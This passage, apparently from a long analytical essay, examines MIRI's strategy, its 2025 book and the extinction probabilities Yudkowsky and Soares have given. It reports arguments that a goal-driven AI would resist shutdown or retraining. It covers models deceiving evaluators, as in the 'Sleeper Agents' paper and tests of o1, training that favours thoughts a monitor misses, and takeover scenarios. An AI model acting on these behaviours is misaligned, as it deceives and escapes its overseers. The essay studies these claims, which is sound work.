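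Duleba's strategy did little to make MIRI's view easier to test. She wrote that MIRI was not focusing on demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because other groups were better at them. She also thought nobody could really demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most until it was too late. This follows from Yudkowsky's argument that there will be only one try, but it means reassuring results from weaker systems could do little to lower MIRI's confidence. She did want MIRI to keep debating highly technical audiences, because only they could hold it to a high standard.

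### Staff, output and money

At the start of 2024 the communications team was Bensinger, who had done most of this work alone since 2014, and Duleba. Stewart joined in February, and Howe and another writer, Joe Rogero, in late April. The technical governance team hoped to grow from two people to between five and eight by the end of the year. By May MIRI had answered a request from the US Office of Management and Budget for information on how the government should buy AI.

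MIRI's research staff shrank in 2024, although Bourgon had written in January that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team. At the end of June the Agent Foundations team left. It worked on the theory of goal-directed reasoners, which had been MIRI's main subject from 2013. MIRI's newsletter described the departure as a parting of ways and said that Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues would continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it as part of its change of strategy. He had been without a job for more than a month and had not yet found funding.

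The closure is stronger evidence of MIRI's technical pessimism than anything Bourgon wrote in January, because it meant losing researchers MIRI had employed for years. A shortage of money probably does not explain the closure, since MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

MIRI's projected spending under the new strategy also stayed within its recent range. Its annual expenses between 2019 and 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020, and it projected $5.6 million for 2024. It expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025 as it hired more people, but called this estimate highly uncertain.

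MIRI published little in 2024. It missed its planned launch dates for the new website, partly because of trouble with developers and changes of plan. Howe thought the writing was the bigger problem, since the staff had to explain upsetting and sometimes technical ideas to people who knew much less about AI than MIRI's usual readers. He reported that the staff agreed on the nature of the danger and the need for a global halt, but disagreed surprisingly often about what would persuade people. The senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group often doubted the other's approach. By spring Duleba had concluded that these disagreements were a major obstacle to finishing anything. Some of the team were disappointed with how little they published, and Howe wrote that in 2025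 they would rather publish on time, even if not fully satisfied with the wording.

MIRI had planned to hold its first fundraiser since 2019, but called it off because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. It did not know how many donors to its alignment research would also fund communications and policy. One reader of the end-of-year update asked why anyone should give to MIRI when it had described so little of its work. A member of the communications team replied that much of the year had gone into hiring, moving to a larger office and starting long projects, and that it was reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal the following year.

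## The wording and argument of the 2025 book

The short book for general readers that Duleba had planned came out on 16 September 2025. MIRI's post *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions and other help. Soares co-wrote the book. His view had been hard to determine from the documents of 2022 and 2023, but he now stated the claim as flatly as Yudkowsky did.

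### The thesis beside the TIME sentence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) states its thesis in one long sentence near the beginning. The table sets each clause beside Yudkowsky's main sentence in TIME.

| Part of the claim | TIME, March 2023 | The book, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Nobody in particular | "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" |
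| What they build | "a superhumanly smart AI" | "an artificial superintelligence" |
| Methods | Included in "the current circumstances" | "anything remotely like current techniques" |
| Knowledge | Included in "the current circumstances" | "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" |
| Outcome | "literally everyone on Earth will die" | "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" |
| Confidence | "the most likely result" | No hedge |

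The book predicts the same outcome as Yudkowsky did in 2023. Its clause about companies and groups means that it makes no difference who builds the AI, which was also his view then. He wrote in TIME that the technology "can have no true owner" and would kill everyone in the United States and in China, and he wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries.

The book's condition about the AI itself is slightly narrower because it covers only superintelligence, while a "superhumanly smart" AI might be only somewhat better than the best scientists. Taken literally, the book's sentence allows for an AI that is smarter than people and doesn't kill them. MIRI expects AI to pass through that stage quickly, so the difference matters more to people who think the stage could last for years.

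The condition about circumstances has changed too. If governments gave the work to one careful team with no rivals and no deadline, and the team used today's methods, its circumstances would be very different from those of 2023. A reader could reasonably think that the TIME sentence didn't cover that case. The book's sentence does cover it, because the techniques and the understanding would be the same as now. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only a little more than Yudkowsky did in 2023, though, because he had counted the state of the science among the circumstances.

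The most visible difference is in confidence. In the book's main sentence, Yudkowsky and Soares replace "the most likely result" with the flat statement that everyone "will die". They explicitly rule out a milder reading by adding that they are "not exaggerating for effect". But the flat wording is as old as the hedged wording, since Yudkowsky had also written flat sentences in the TIME article and in his notes to it.

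They also call the claim "the most direct extrapolation" from present knowledge, evidence and "institutional conduct". The behaviour of companies and governments, which was part of the "circumstances" in TIME, is now part of the evidence. An extrapolation can fail if the conditions it rests on change, and the authors allow for this when they write that "the default outcome is lethal".

The title drops every condition except that someone builds it. The subtitles are milder. The American one is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, in which "would" still suggests a condition, though Publishers Weekly's short review misprints it as "Will". The British one is *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, according to Penguin's page for the book. Publishers usually have a say in subtitles, so these differences are weak evidence of how certain the authors were.

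Yudkowsky and Soares sound more hopeful than Yudkowsky did in his notes to the TIME article, where he wrote, "I expect that we all die." They say the situation "is not hopeless", because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. They could believe this and still think that people probably won't prevent it, so it doesn't show that either man's overall probability of extinction had fallen. They also say they wrote the book hoping to rally decision-makers and ordinary people, which gave them a good reason not to dwell on the chance of failure.

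### From machine learning to extinction

Most chapter titles state a step in the argument. MIRI makes the same argument in *The Problem*, an essay Bensinger wrote with major contributions from Howe. According to MIRI, they wrote it independently of the book, although Yudkowsky and Soares both reviewed it. The essay is useful here because it contains recent examples that Yudkowsky could not have used in 2022 or early 2023.

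The book's argument depends first on superintelligence being possible. According to *Resources for Chapter 1*, a page in the online supplement, the first chapter answers whether machines can become smarter than people and whether intelligence has a practical limit. MIRI argues that there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Human brains could not grow much larger without a wider birth canal, which would make walking harder. But Lawfare notes that the book's "real focus" is on what happens if engineers succeed in building superintelligence.

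**Developers grow AIs rather than craft them.** This premise is old, since Yudkowsky had already written in TIME that nobody could decode what went on inside a neural network, and "grown" is mainly a better word for it. The book's second chapter also explains gradient descent to general readers, as *Resources for Chapter 2* notes, while the TIME article did not describe how developers make an AI.

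MIRI supports the premise with statements from people who study the insides of neural networks. In June 2024 Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, agreed. He thought it absurd to conclude from the field's progress that researchers were "on top of this".

MIRI adds that better tools for reading an AI's thoughts would not be enough. The same abilities make a system both useful and dangerous, so researchers won't find a separate part responsible for bad behaviour. If developers use an imperfect detector for dangerous thoughts and reject every version of an AI that triggers it, some of the remaining versions will have no dangerous thoughts, but others will have dangerous thoughts that the detector misses. The more heavily developers rely on the detector during training, the more they favour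 thoughts that it cannot find. Yudkowsky had already made this point in "AGI Ruin", and by 2025 MIRI had new support for it.

**A capable AI pursues goals persistently.** MIRI uses Stockfish, the leading chess program, to explain what it means by a goal. Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it never goes easy on an opponent, and it changes its plan whenever someone blocks it. MIRI argues that an AI needs the same persistence to complete any long project in an unpredictable world. It points out that people who find ChatGPT unambitious also find it bad at long tasks, and thinks both observations have the same cause. It cites as evidence o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that plans for longer and gives up less easily than earlier models.

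An AI that persistently pursues a goal has a reason to resist correction even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. MIRI imagines an AI that wants to move a ball up a hill. If people switch it off or give it a different goal, it will stop pushing, so it would see both as obstacles, like a wall on the hillside. Yudkowsky made this argument more briefly in TIME, where he wrote that the danger was "intrinsic" to powerful systems that "optimize hard".

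**Training does not determine what an AI will want.** The book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", makes an argument from human evolution that Yudkowsky had made in 2022. His example then was contraception, and MIRI's in the book is junk food. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food because that taste used to be a good guide to nutrition, and people later invented food with the taste but not the nutrition. MIRI expects an AI to acquire similar substitutes for the goals its developers intended, and to abandon the intended goals once it has enough power to pursue the substitutes directly.

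An obvious objection is that developers have far more control over training than natural selection had over people. *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions the chapter answers. MIRI accepts that deep learning is "much less random", but argues that the two processes are still alike in the way that matters, because each finds simple solutions that work well enough and then builds on them.

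The examples from real AI systems are newer. MIRI cites "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 paper from Anthropic, in which an AI hid its secret instructions from its evaluators and calculated when to lie, though rather poorly. MIRI also reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found similar behaviour in an early version of o1. It mentions Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in early 2023, as an example of what the public sees when developers have polished a system less thoroughly.

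These examples support part of the premise. "Sleeper Agents" deliberately gave its model secret instructions, so the result is evidence that an AI can conceal a goal, but not that ordinary training produces goals nobody intended. Researchers also caught these systems being deceptive. The guest who argued with Yudkowsky in 2021 had predicted that attentive designers would see warning signs, and by 2024 they had seen some. MIRI replies that the first AIs to attempt deception are bound to be bad at it, so their clumsiness should not reassure anyone. Yudkowsky's original prediction was about sufficiently intelligent systems, so clumsy deception by weaker ones neither contradicts nor confirms it.

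**Keeping people alive is not the best way to achieve strange goals.** Yudkowsky had written in TIME that the AI neither loves nor hates you and "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". MIRI repeats this line and gives three ways an indifferent AI might kill everyone. It might use up the air, water, sunlight and food that people need. It might kill people because they could build a rival superintelligence. Or it might build so many machines that their heat and waste make the Earth uninhabitable, possibly within a few months.

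In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares add replies to people who hope for a better outcome. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, they discuss whether a superintelligence would discover that kindness is right, keep people as trading partners or leave them alone in a big universe. The supplement calls such ideas "hopes and copes". None of these ideas appeared in the TIME article.

The hope that AI would trade with humans comes from the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker partner. MIRI answers that the law doesn't apply if the stronger side gains more by taking what the weaker side has. In an invented example, a farmer sells an AI goods worth 10 units a year, but the AI could produce 500 units a year by covering the farm with its own machines. Trading is better for the AI than ignoring the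 farmer, but taking the land is better still. MIRI's own example is that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus animals into glue.

**A superintelligence would win.** In TIME, Yudkowsky compared a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to a war between the eleventh century and the twenty-first. He asked readers to picture a civilisation that thinks "at millions of times human speeds". He also suggested that an AI might get out of its computer by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order.

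MIRI keeps the comparison between centuries but assumes much less speed. Its minimum is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, which would give them about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would still take time, and that faster thinking doesn't speed up everything, just as a car that is a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. It expects a fast thinker to rely on careful planning and simulation, as the designers of space probes do, and to work with tiny machines or microbes that it can test quickly. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, that chapter of the book also discusses whether a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead, and whether the authors are imagining impossible technology.

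This improves the argument. If the conclusion still follows with ten thousand in place of millions, and with an allowance for slow experiments, it depends on weaker assumptions than it did in 2023.

MIRI argues that there is only one try, in nearly the same words Yudkowsky used in TIME, where he wrote about getting things right "on the first really critical try". It compares testing a superintelligence to giving someone power in a board game to see whether they would abuse great power. If they know you are watching, you learn nothing. MIRI thinks developers cannot learn from tests of this kind whether a superintelligence is friendly.

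When MIRI posted the essay on the LessWrong forum in August 2025, readers argued about whether this premise needs a fast takeoff. One commenter who defended MIRI's position said it does not, and compared AI to a dragon that will eventually be strong enough to burn down the city. Its owners can learn a lot while it is small, but they have to hope that what they learned applies to the adult, and they get only one chance to find out. If the dragon took ten years to grow up instead of a day, they would have more time to study it, but they still could not safely test the adult. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said only that he wasn't sure a slower takeoff would help.

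The book argues that AI companies are not ready. The title of its eleventh chapter compares their work on alignment to alchemy. According to *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter also discusses whether developers could direct an AI to solve alignment for them. Yudkowsky had already ridiculed this plan in TIME.

On this point, MIRI could report new events since the TIME article. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to align superintelligence and announced that its existing methods would not work on systems much smarter than people. MIRI recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after many resignations, and that the team's leader, Jan Leike, said the company had been cutting corners on safety. This is good evidence about how seriously OpenAI took the project, but weaker evidence about whether the plan could have worked, because the team hardly had time to try it.

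MIRI also became less hopeful about how long a solution would take. *The Problem* says it could easily take "multiple generations of researchers", whereas Yudkowsky had suggested about 30 years in his TIME article. It adds that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail to recognise which solutions were safe. This fits what Yudkowsky had said about academic institutions by January 2024, and it is one of the few points on which the 2025 argument is clearly more pessimistic than that of March 2023.

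### Predicting the end without the path

In the second part of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI wipes out humanity. On the book's website they call it "one possible extinction scenario". In the supplement's *Resources for Part II* they say that it "isn't a prediction", and that a longer book would have included several such stories. They explain that each choice in a story may look plausible, but a few choices are enough to make the whole story unlikely. If a story depends on ten choices and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of being right.

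The authors are much more confident about the outcome than about the events leading to it. *Resources for Introduction*, the supplement to the book's introduction, has a section headed "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", which describes the exact course of events as a hard call and the outcome as an easier one, because many paths lead to it. Publishers Weekly understood the authors this way, writing that they cannot predict how humanity would die but are "certain" that it would.

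Chess is the usual illustration. Someone playing Stockfish can be much surer that they will lose than of any single move it will make, because they could predict its moves only if they played as well as it does. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME about a ten-year-old playing Stockfish 15. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook and asks people to think of the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than humans.

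The reasoning is easy to write down. If the possible courses of events are separate paths, then:

**chance of extinction = the sum, over all paths, of (chance of the path × chance that it ends in extinction)**

As an invented example, suppose the world could take 1,000 equally likely paths, and 970 of them end with everyone dead. Each path has only a 0.1% chance, so nobody can say which one the world will take, but the chance of extinction is 97%. If only 500 of the paths ended that way, the path would be just as hard to predict, but the chance of extinction would be 50%. So a person can consistently be confident about the end without knowing the path, but they need a separate reason to think that nearly all the paths end badly.

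Chess illustrates the premise that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, but it doesn't support the premise that there would be a conflict. We know Stockfish's goal because its programmers designed it to win, which means making the other player lose, but nobody knows what a superintelligence would want.

MIRI fills this gap with its argument about resources and control. It admits that nobody can guess the AI's particular goals, just as nobody could have guessed that people would enjoy slapstick comedy, but it thinks that most possible goals would bring the AI into conflict with people. It warns against treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely because the details are unknown, just as a lottery ticket doesn't have a 50% chance of winning because it can either win or lose.

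The lottery comparison works if an AI's goals are something like a random draw from all possible goals. But developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which might make goals compatible with human life much more common than in a random draw. Yudkowsky and Soares think training has far too little control over an AI's goals for this to prevent extinction. Their confidence about the outcome therefore rests mostly on the premise that training does not determine what an AI will want, and the chess comparison gives a reader who doubts that premise little extra reason for confidence.

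Yudkowsky had relied on the same idea in 2022 and 2023 but explained it less fully. In the 2025 book, the authors use it to decide which claims to hedge. They say they are unsure about dates, technologies and the order of events, but they state the outcome without hedging.

### How cautiously MIRI writes

MIRI's own documents are often worded more mildly than the book. *The Problem* calls extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. The book sets nearly the same two conditions, but its "will die" doesn't allow for exceptions as "expected" does. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 92% could sign MIRI's sentence without reservation, but would have to set aside some doubt to sign the book's. MIRI's researchers had not all been equally pessimistic in earlier years, so more of them may have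 been able to accept the milder wording.

On its home page, MIRI calls extinction "the most likely outcome", and Yudkowsky also used the adjective "likely" in his main sentence in TIME. MIRI limits this claim to superintelligence developed and deployed "any time soon", a limit that the book's sentence lacks. But a few lines earlier, MIRI calls extinction the "default consequence" of creating superintelligence, with no condition about methods or dates.

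MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, the short version of *The Problem*, is an especially clear case because it states that "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" but hedges each step of the argument. Sufficiently intelligent AIs "will likely" develop goals of their own. The field seems "very unlikely" to find a reliable way of choosing those goals in time. A superintelligence without worthwhile goals would be "very likely" to cause extinction. If a reader gives each step a 95% chance, assuming the earlier steps are right, the chance that all three are right is about 86%. To reach 90%, the reader would have to give each step more than 96%, which is a high probability to describe as "likely".

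MIRI therefore writes many of its sentences more cautiously, but there is little reason to think its view is more cautious. The unhedged claim appears in both the essay and the briefing. *The Problem* follows it with "This is true" and says it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system.

Some of the same people also worked on both the book and MIRI's own publications. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thanks "Mitch, Rob, and the rest of the MIRI communications team" for assembling the supplement, and MIRI's technical governance team for help with a draft treaty. Howe and Bensinger had also written *The Problem*, which the book's authors had reviewed. Comparing MIRI with its two leaders therefore partly means comparing different kinds of writing by the same small group.

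MIRI had planned to put the nuance that would not fit in the book in its online supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares printed a code at the end of each chapter that takes readers to the matching page. Some of those pages answer direct challenges to their confidence. *Resources for Chapter 12*, for example, addresses the objection that nobody will ever be able to prove a superintelligence safe, so people must accept some risk. But in *Resources for Introduction* they say that they wrote the book "to cover the entire core argument" by itself. They evidently thought that the argument could stand without any qualification that appears only online.

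MIRI's essay *The Problem* was also less careful than the book in at least one place. MIRI claimed there that AI "vastly outstrips" every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or "very soon afterwards". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, objected on LessWrong that this was false for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming. A commenter defending the essay agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". The commenter estimated that computers took about eight years to go from playing Go passably to far surpassing every human, and about forty years to do the same in chess.

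Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris thought the exaggeration affected the argument. If AIs about as capable as people exist for several years before superintelligence does, researchers can study them, test them and perhaps use them to work on alignment. Shlegeris did not claim this would be enough to save anyone, but he thought a fair account of the danger had to mention those years. One of the essay's editors replied that the distinction would mean little to its intended readers. The editor was about 70% confident that most of the essay's points would also hold in a slow takeoff, which is much less confidence than the essay conveys.

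The defender of the essay said the exchange had strengthened the case for a rewrite. MIRI's website has a copy of *The Problem*, last modified in December 2025, that is slightly milder about board games than the LessWrong copy. The LessWrong copy describes the Go program AlphaGo Zero as "vastly more capable" than any human player after three days of training, while MIRI's copy has only "more capable". MIRI may have toned down its copy after the argument, or someone may have strengthened the text when posting it on LessWrong.

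## The numbers Yudkowsky and Soares have given

Yudkowsky and Soares have seldom put a percentage on their claim about AI extinction, and the few they have given come with different conditions and time limits. The drop from 99% in 2023 to a little over 50% in 2026 is therefore not evidence that they became less confident.

### Yudkowsky's figures

Yudkowsky's 2022 posts "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin" contain no estimate of the chance of extinction. The "0%" in "Death with Dignity" was loose wording. When a reader later blamed that post for making it popular to exchange p(doom) figures, Yudkowsky replied that it "at no point tried to give an absolute number" (the exchange is reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*). The 50% in "AGI Ruin" is the risk he would have accepted from an AGI, not his estimate of the risk.

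Yudkowsky gave his clearest figure in a conversation with James W. Phillips, a former science adviser to the British prime minister. The Spectator printed an edited transcript on 15 July 2023, *‘We need to be terrified for our lives’* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023). When Phillips asked how confident he was that everyone dies, Yudkowsky said the probability was "like 99 per cent" if people built a superintelligence with anything remotely like "the current technology and the current social situation". By the social situation he meant that the heads of major AI laboratories denied there could be any problem and everyone plunged ahead. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed the statement on extinction risk, so this part of his condition fitted some laboratories better than others.

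Later in the conversation he dropped the condition and said, "I predict we are all going to die", but gave no probability. He was much less sure about the date, saying first that "we have maybe got another five years" and then that he couldn't tell whether humanity was three years from doom or 15.

He gave a similar answer to Tom Lamont of the Guardian. holo.mg's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024) quotes the article in its entry for 17 February 2024. He said that if someone forced him to put probabilities on things, the time remaining looked "more like five years than 50 years", though it could be two or ten. He thought humanity had "a shred of a chance", but again gave no percentage.

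Yudkowsky's highest figure is undated. It comes from Kevin Roose's profile of him, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, which the New York Times published on 12 September 2025. Roose recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him. In DT Next's reprint of the profile, *DoomsdAI*, Roose doesn't say when they first met. He mentions sitting down with Yudkowsky several times "in recent months", but not whether the first meeting was one of these. The 99.5% is therefore a journalist's recollection of an undated remark, and shouldn't be listed as Yudkowsky's estimate for 2025. In the same profile, Yudkowsky tells people to "Stop making up these numbers."

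Roose also reports the figure without a condition. Taken literally, it is an overall probability for the period of Roose's lifetime. Because an overall probability can't be higher than either of its factors, Yudkowsky would have had to be at least 99.5% sure that someone would build superintelligence while Roose was alive, and at least 99.5% sure that it would then be fatal. That leaves a 0.5% chance that any treaty, lucky accident or technical surprise would prevent this outcome. He may have meant that, or he may have stated a condition that Roose left out of his opening sentence.

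Lists of p(doom) values often give Yudkowsky's as "more than 95%", also without a date. That figure adds nothing to the dated statements, since 99% and 99.5% are both more than 95%.

### Why he dislikes giving them

The Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) reports that asking people for their p(doom) became almost common in Silicon Valley and even outside it, and that Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15%. Yudkowsky had wanted people to stop asking. He complains that the figures omit what people will do about the danger, that they work like astrological signs, and that they misrepresent how he thinks. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he calls them "pretty rough log-odds" and says that forcing one's intuitions into this form may do violence to one's own mind.

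On a log-odds scale, large differences in doubt can hide behind small differences in percentage.

| Chance that everyone dies | Odds of death to survival | Log₂ odds of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about −3.2 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | about −4.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about −6.6 |
| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | about −7.6 |

Going from 99% to 99.5% halves the chance of survival, a loss of one unit on the scale Yudkowsky used to define dignity. But if his numbers are as rough as he says, he could easily have given either one on different days without changing his mind, so the difference between them is weak evidence that his view changed.

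Yudkowsky has long disliked such numbers. A commenter on the thread quotes a 2008 essay in which he advised against turning non-numerical judgements into what look like probabilities, and wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers." He also says he spent two decades trying to stop people from trading guesses about when AGI would arrive. Roose remembers this differently. According to DT Next, he wrote that Yudkowsky once predicted the arrival of superhuman AI "with mathematical precision" and that the way he talks about doom has changed. Both accounts may be partly true, since Yudkowsky could have made such predictions despite disliking them. His refusal to give a number in 2025 is poor evidence that he had become less certain, because he also told Roose at the time that if the probability is "quite large", people should deal with it.

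Several readers of the thread defended giving numbers. One thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving a final estimate, and found Yudkowsky's refusal especially odd because he has such strong opinions on the subject. Another said that numbers are clear and let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. A third sided with Yudkowsky and compared a p(doom) to an average. Two people who both report an average of seven will probably assume they agree, although their underlying data may not overlap at all.

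The comparison with averages is a good reason to distrust a bare number, but not to withhold one that comes with its condition and reasoning. Yudkowsky gave both with his 99% in July 2023, which also met his own demand that any such probability should depend on what people do. He prefers to ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, but answering that also requires choosing a probability. One commenter asked whether a policy "prevents" extinction if it lowers the chance to 50%, to 10% or to 1%.

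### Soares's figures

Soares gave a clear percentage in the summer of 2025. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a news item of 2 August, and dev.ua's *Ex-Google engineer* both report that he told The Times the probability of extinction was "at least 95%" if humanity continues on its current path. Both cover the same interview, so they count as one estimate.

Like the "upward of 90%" in *The Problem*, this figure includes the chance that no company succeeds in building superintelligence. Soares must therefore put the chance of death at 95% or more if the path does lead to superintelligence. Of his figures from 2025 and 2026, this one is the closest to a conditional probability, and it meets the threshold for near-certainty.

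On other occasions Soares gave his view without a number. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), the podcast host Spencer Greenberg asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all. Soares answered that with anything remotely like modern methods and understanding, "building it anytime soon would be a death sentence". When Greenberg summarised the argument as saying that powerful AIs without good values "might" greatly harm or kill people, Soares said "might" was too weak. The episode came out on 16 October 2025, but Soares spoke of the book as not yet on sale, so the interview probably dates from that summer.

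At a summit in Washington, D.C., Soares called other people's estimates as high as 25% "wildly optimistic", according to *Is humanity on a collision course with AI?*, a summary of a Fast Company article. This implies that his own estimate is much higher, but it could be 60% or 99%.

RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), the programme note for a New Zealand radio interview of 29 October, reports Soares as saying it is a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. A child born that month would finish school in about 2043. If nearly every child who isn't killed by AI finishes, the chance of death by AI before then must be above about 50% for the claim to be true. If one child in ten would fail to finish for some other reason, the threshold drops to 45%. The claim is unconditional, so it gives an overall probability of death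 by AI within about 18 years.

Soares gave his latest figure on a podcast with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of the Atlantic. Thompson asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years. As Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point". He also said that he didn't think the outcome was inevitable. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) quotes him as adding that people "could absolutely still stop this race".

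The table puts the dated and undated figures together. The first two rows come from the same conversation.

| Date | Speaker | Figure | Condition | Time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Yudkowsky | "like 99 per cent" | Someone builds superintelligence with technology and a social situation like those of 2023 | None | Phillips and Yudkowsky |
| July 2023 | Yudkowsky | "maybe" five years left; doom could be 3 or 15 years away | None | A forecast of the date itself | Phillips and Yudkowsky |
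| February 2024 | Yudkowsky | Time left nearer to 5 years than 50; could be 2 or 10 | None | A forecast of the date itself | holo.mg |
| Unknown; reported September 2025 | Yudkowsky | 99.5% | None reported | Roose's lifetime, by implication | The New York Times |
| February 2025 | MIRI's research leadership | "upward of 90%" | No aggressive near-term policy response | None | MIRI |
| August 2025 | Soares | "at least 95%" | Humanity stays on its current path | None | dev.ua |
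| Undated | Soares | 25% is "wildly optimistic" | None reported | None | *Is humanity on a collision course with AI?* |
| October 2025 | Soares | Death by AI likelier than finishing school, so roughly 50% or more | None | About 2043, by implication | RNZ |
| October 2026 | Soares | "More than 50%" | None | Ten years | Gioino |

### More than 50% within a decade

Someone who had read only the book's title might take "more than 50%" for a retreat. But Thompson had asked Soares for an overall probability with a deadline, which is the chance that someone builds superintelligence in time multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if they do. Suppose Soares puts the second factor at 95%, the lowest value that fits his statement of August 2025. If b is the chance that someone builds superintelligence within the decade, his answer requires:

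**0.95 × b > 0.50, so b > 0.50 / 0.95, or about 53%**

He only has to think someone is slightly more likely than not to build superintelligence by October 2036. The same calculation works for other values of the second factor.

| Chance that everyone dies if someone builds it | Chance of superintelligence within the decade must be above |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 51% |
| 95% | about 53% |
| 75% | about 67% |
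| 60% | about 83% |
| 50% | 100%, which is impossible |

Soares's figure is compatible with near-certainty but doesn't demonstrate it, because someone who considered superintelligence only 60% likely to be fatal could have given the same answer if they were confident enough that it was coming soon. Another part of the interview provides better evidence. Gioino reports that Soares compared his confidence to that of someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, in that he is sure of the result but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate.

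The calculation assumes that superintelligence and extinction happen at nearly the same time. If an AI built in 2035 took three years to kill everyone, extinction would come after the deadline, and b would have to be higher to make up for such cases. Soares probably expects only a short gap, since he said a real escaped AI would likely move faster than the one in the book's story.

Soares's statement that extinction is not inevitable concerns the first factor, whether anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks people can still stop the race, and if they do, nobody builds superintelligence and the conditional claim does not apply. Yudkowsky had said much the same in July 2023, when he saw "some tiny shred of hope" in governments because he was asking them for something simple, to back off and make sure everyone else did too. Soares sounded more hopeful in 2026 than Yudkowsky did in 2023, but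 a difference between two people does not show that either changed his view.

### Comparing one year with another

Yudkowsky's two forecasts of the time remaining allow the fairest comparison over time. In both July 2023 and February 2024, his central guess was roughly five years, with a wide range around it, so his view evidently stayed about the same. The low ends of the ranges, three years in the first forecast and two in the second, had passed by late 2026, but he had offered them only as possibilities. The five-year guesses run out in July 2028 and February 2029.

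Soares's statements of October 2025 and October 2026 can also be compared, with some care. The later one is stronger, because a chance above 50% by 2036 implies a chance above 50% by 2043, but not the reverse. A 50% risk spread evenly over 18 years would come to only about 32% in the first ten. Soares may therefore have come to expect superintelligence sooner, and his phrase "at this point" suggests that something had changed. But "more than 50%" is a minimum, and he could have believed in 2025 that the next decade was already that dangerous, since nobody had asked him. If he did come to expect superintelligence sooner, that alone would raise his probability for the decade, even if he thought it no more lethal than before.

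In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote in 2025 that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. These forecasts are about when AI will surpass people, so they bear on the first factor and cannot confirm or contradict any figure for the second.

Yudkowsky's 99% and Soares's "at least 95%" are not evidence of a decline. The speakers and conditions differ, and 99% is itself at least 95%. For similar reasons, Soares's 95% does not show that MIRI had become more certain since it wrote "upward of 90%" six months earlier. No one can compare the 99.5% with a figure from another year until Roose or Yudkowsky says when they met.

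Surveys of MIRI's staff don't show how likely they thought extinction was. In his 2021 survey, Rob Bensinger asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. That outcome includes extinction but also futures in which people survive, so a researcher could consistently give it a high probability and extinction a lower one.

Yudkowsky's only dated percentage in the table is from July 2023, and Soares's dated figures are all from 2025 and 2026. No two of these percentages share the same question, condition and deadline, so they cannot show whether confidence in the conditional claim moved by a few points. They do make a large fall unlikely, at least up to August 2025, when Soares still put the chance of extinction on the current path at 95% or more.

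## What MIRI asked governments to do, and how its people acted

What MIRI asked governments to do and how its people acted are also evidence of what they believed, alongside their statements and probability estimates. People who had become less sure that superintelligence would kill everyone might ask governments for less, or start planning for old age. But people also choose demands based on what they think is politically achievable, and even a moderate estimate of the risk can justify a drastic demand.

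### A worldwide halt backed by force

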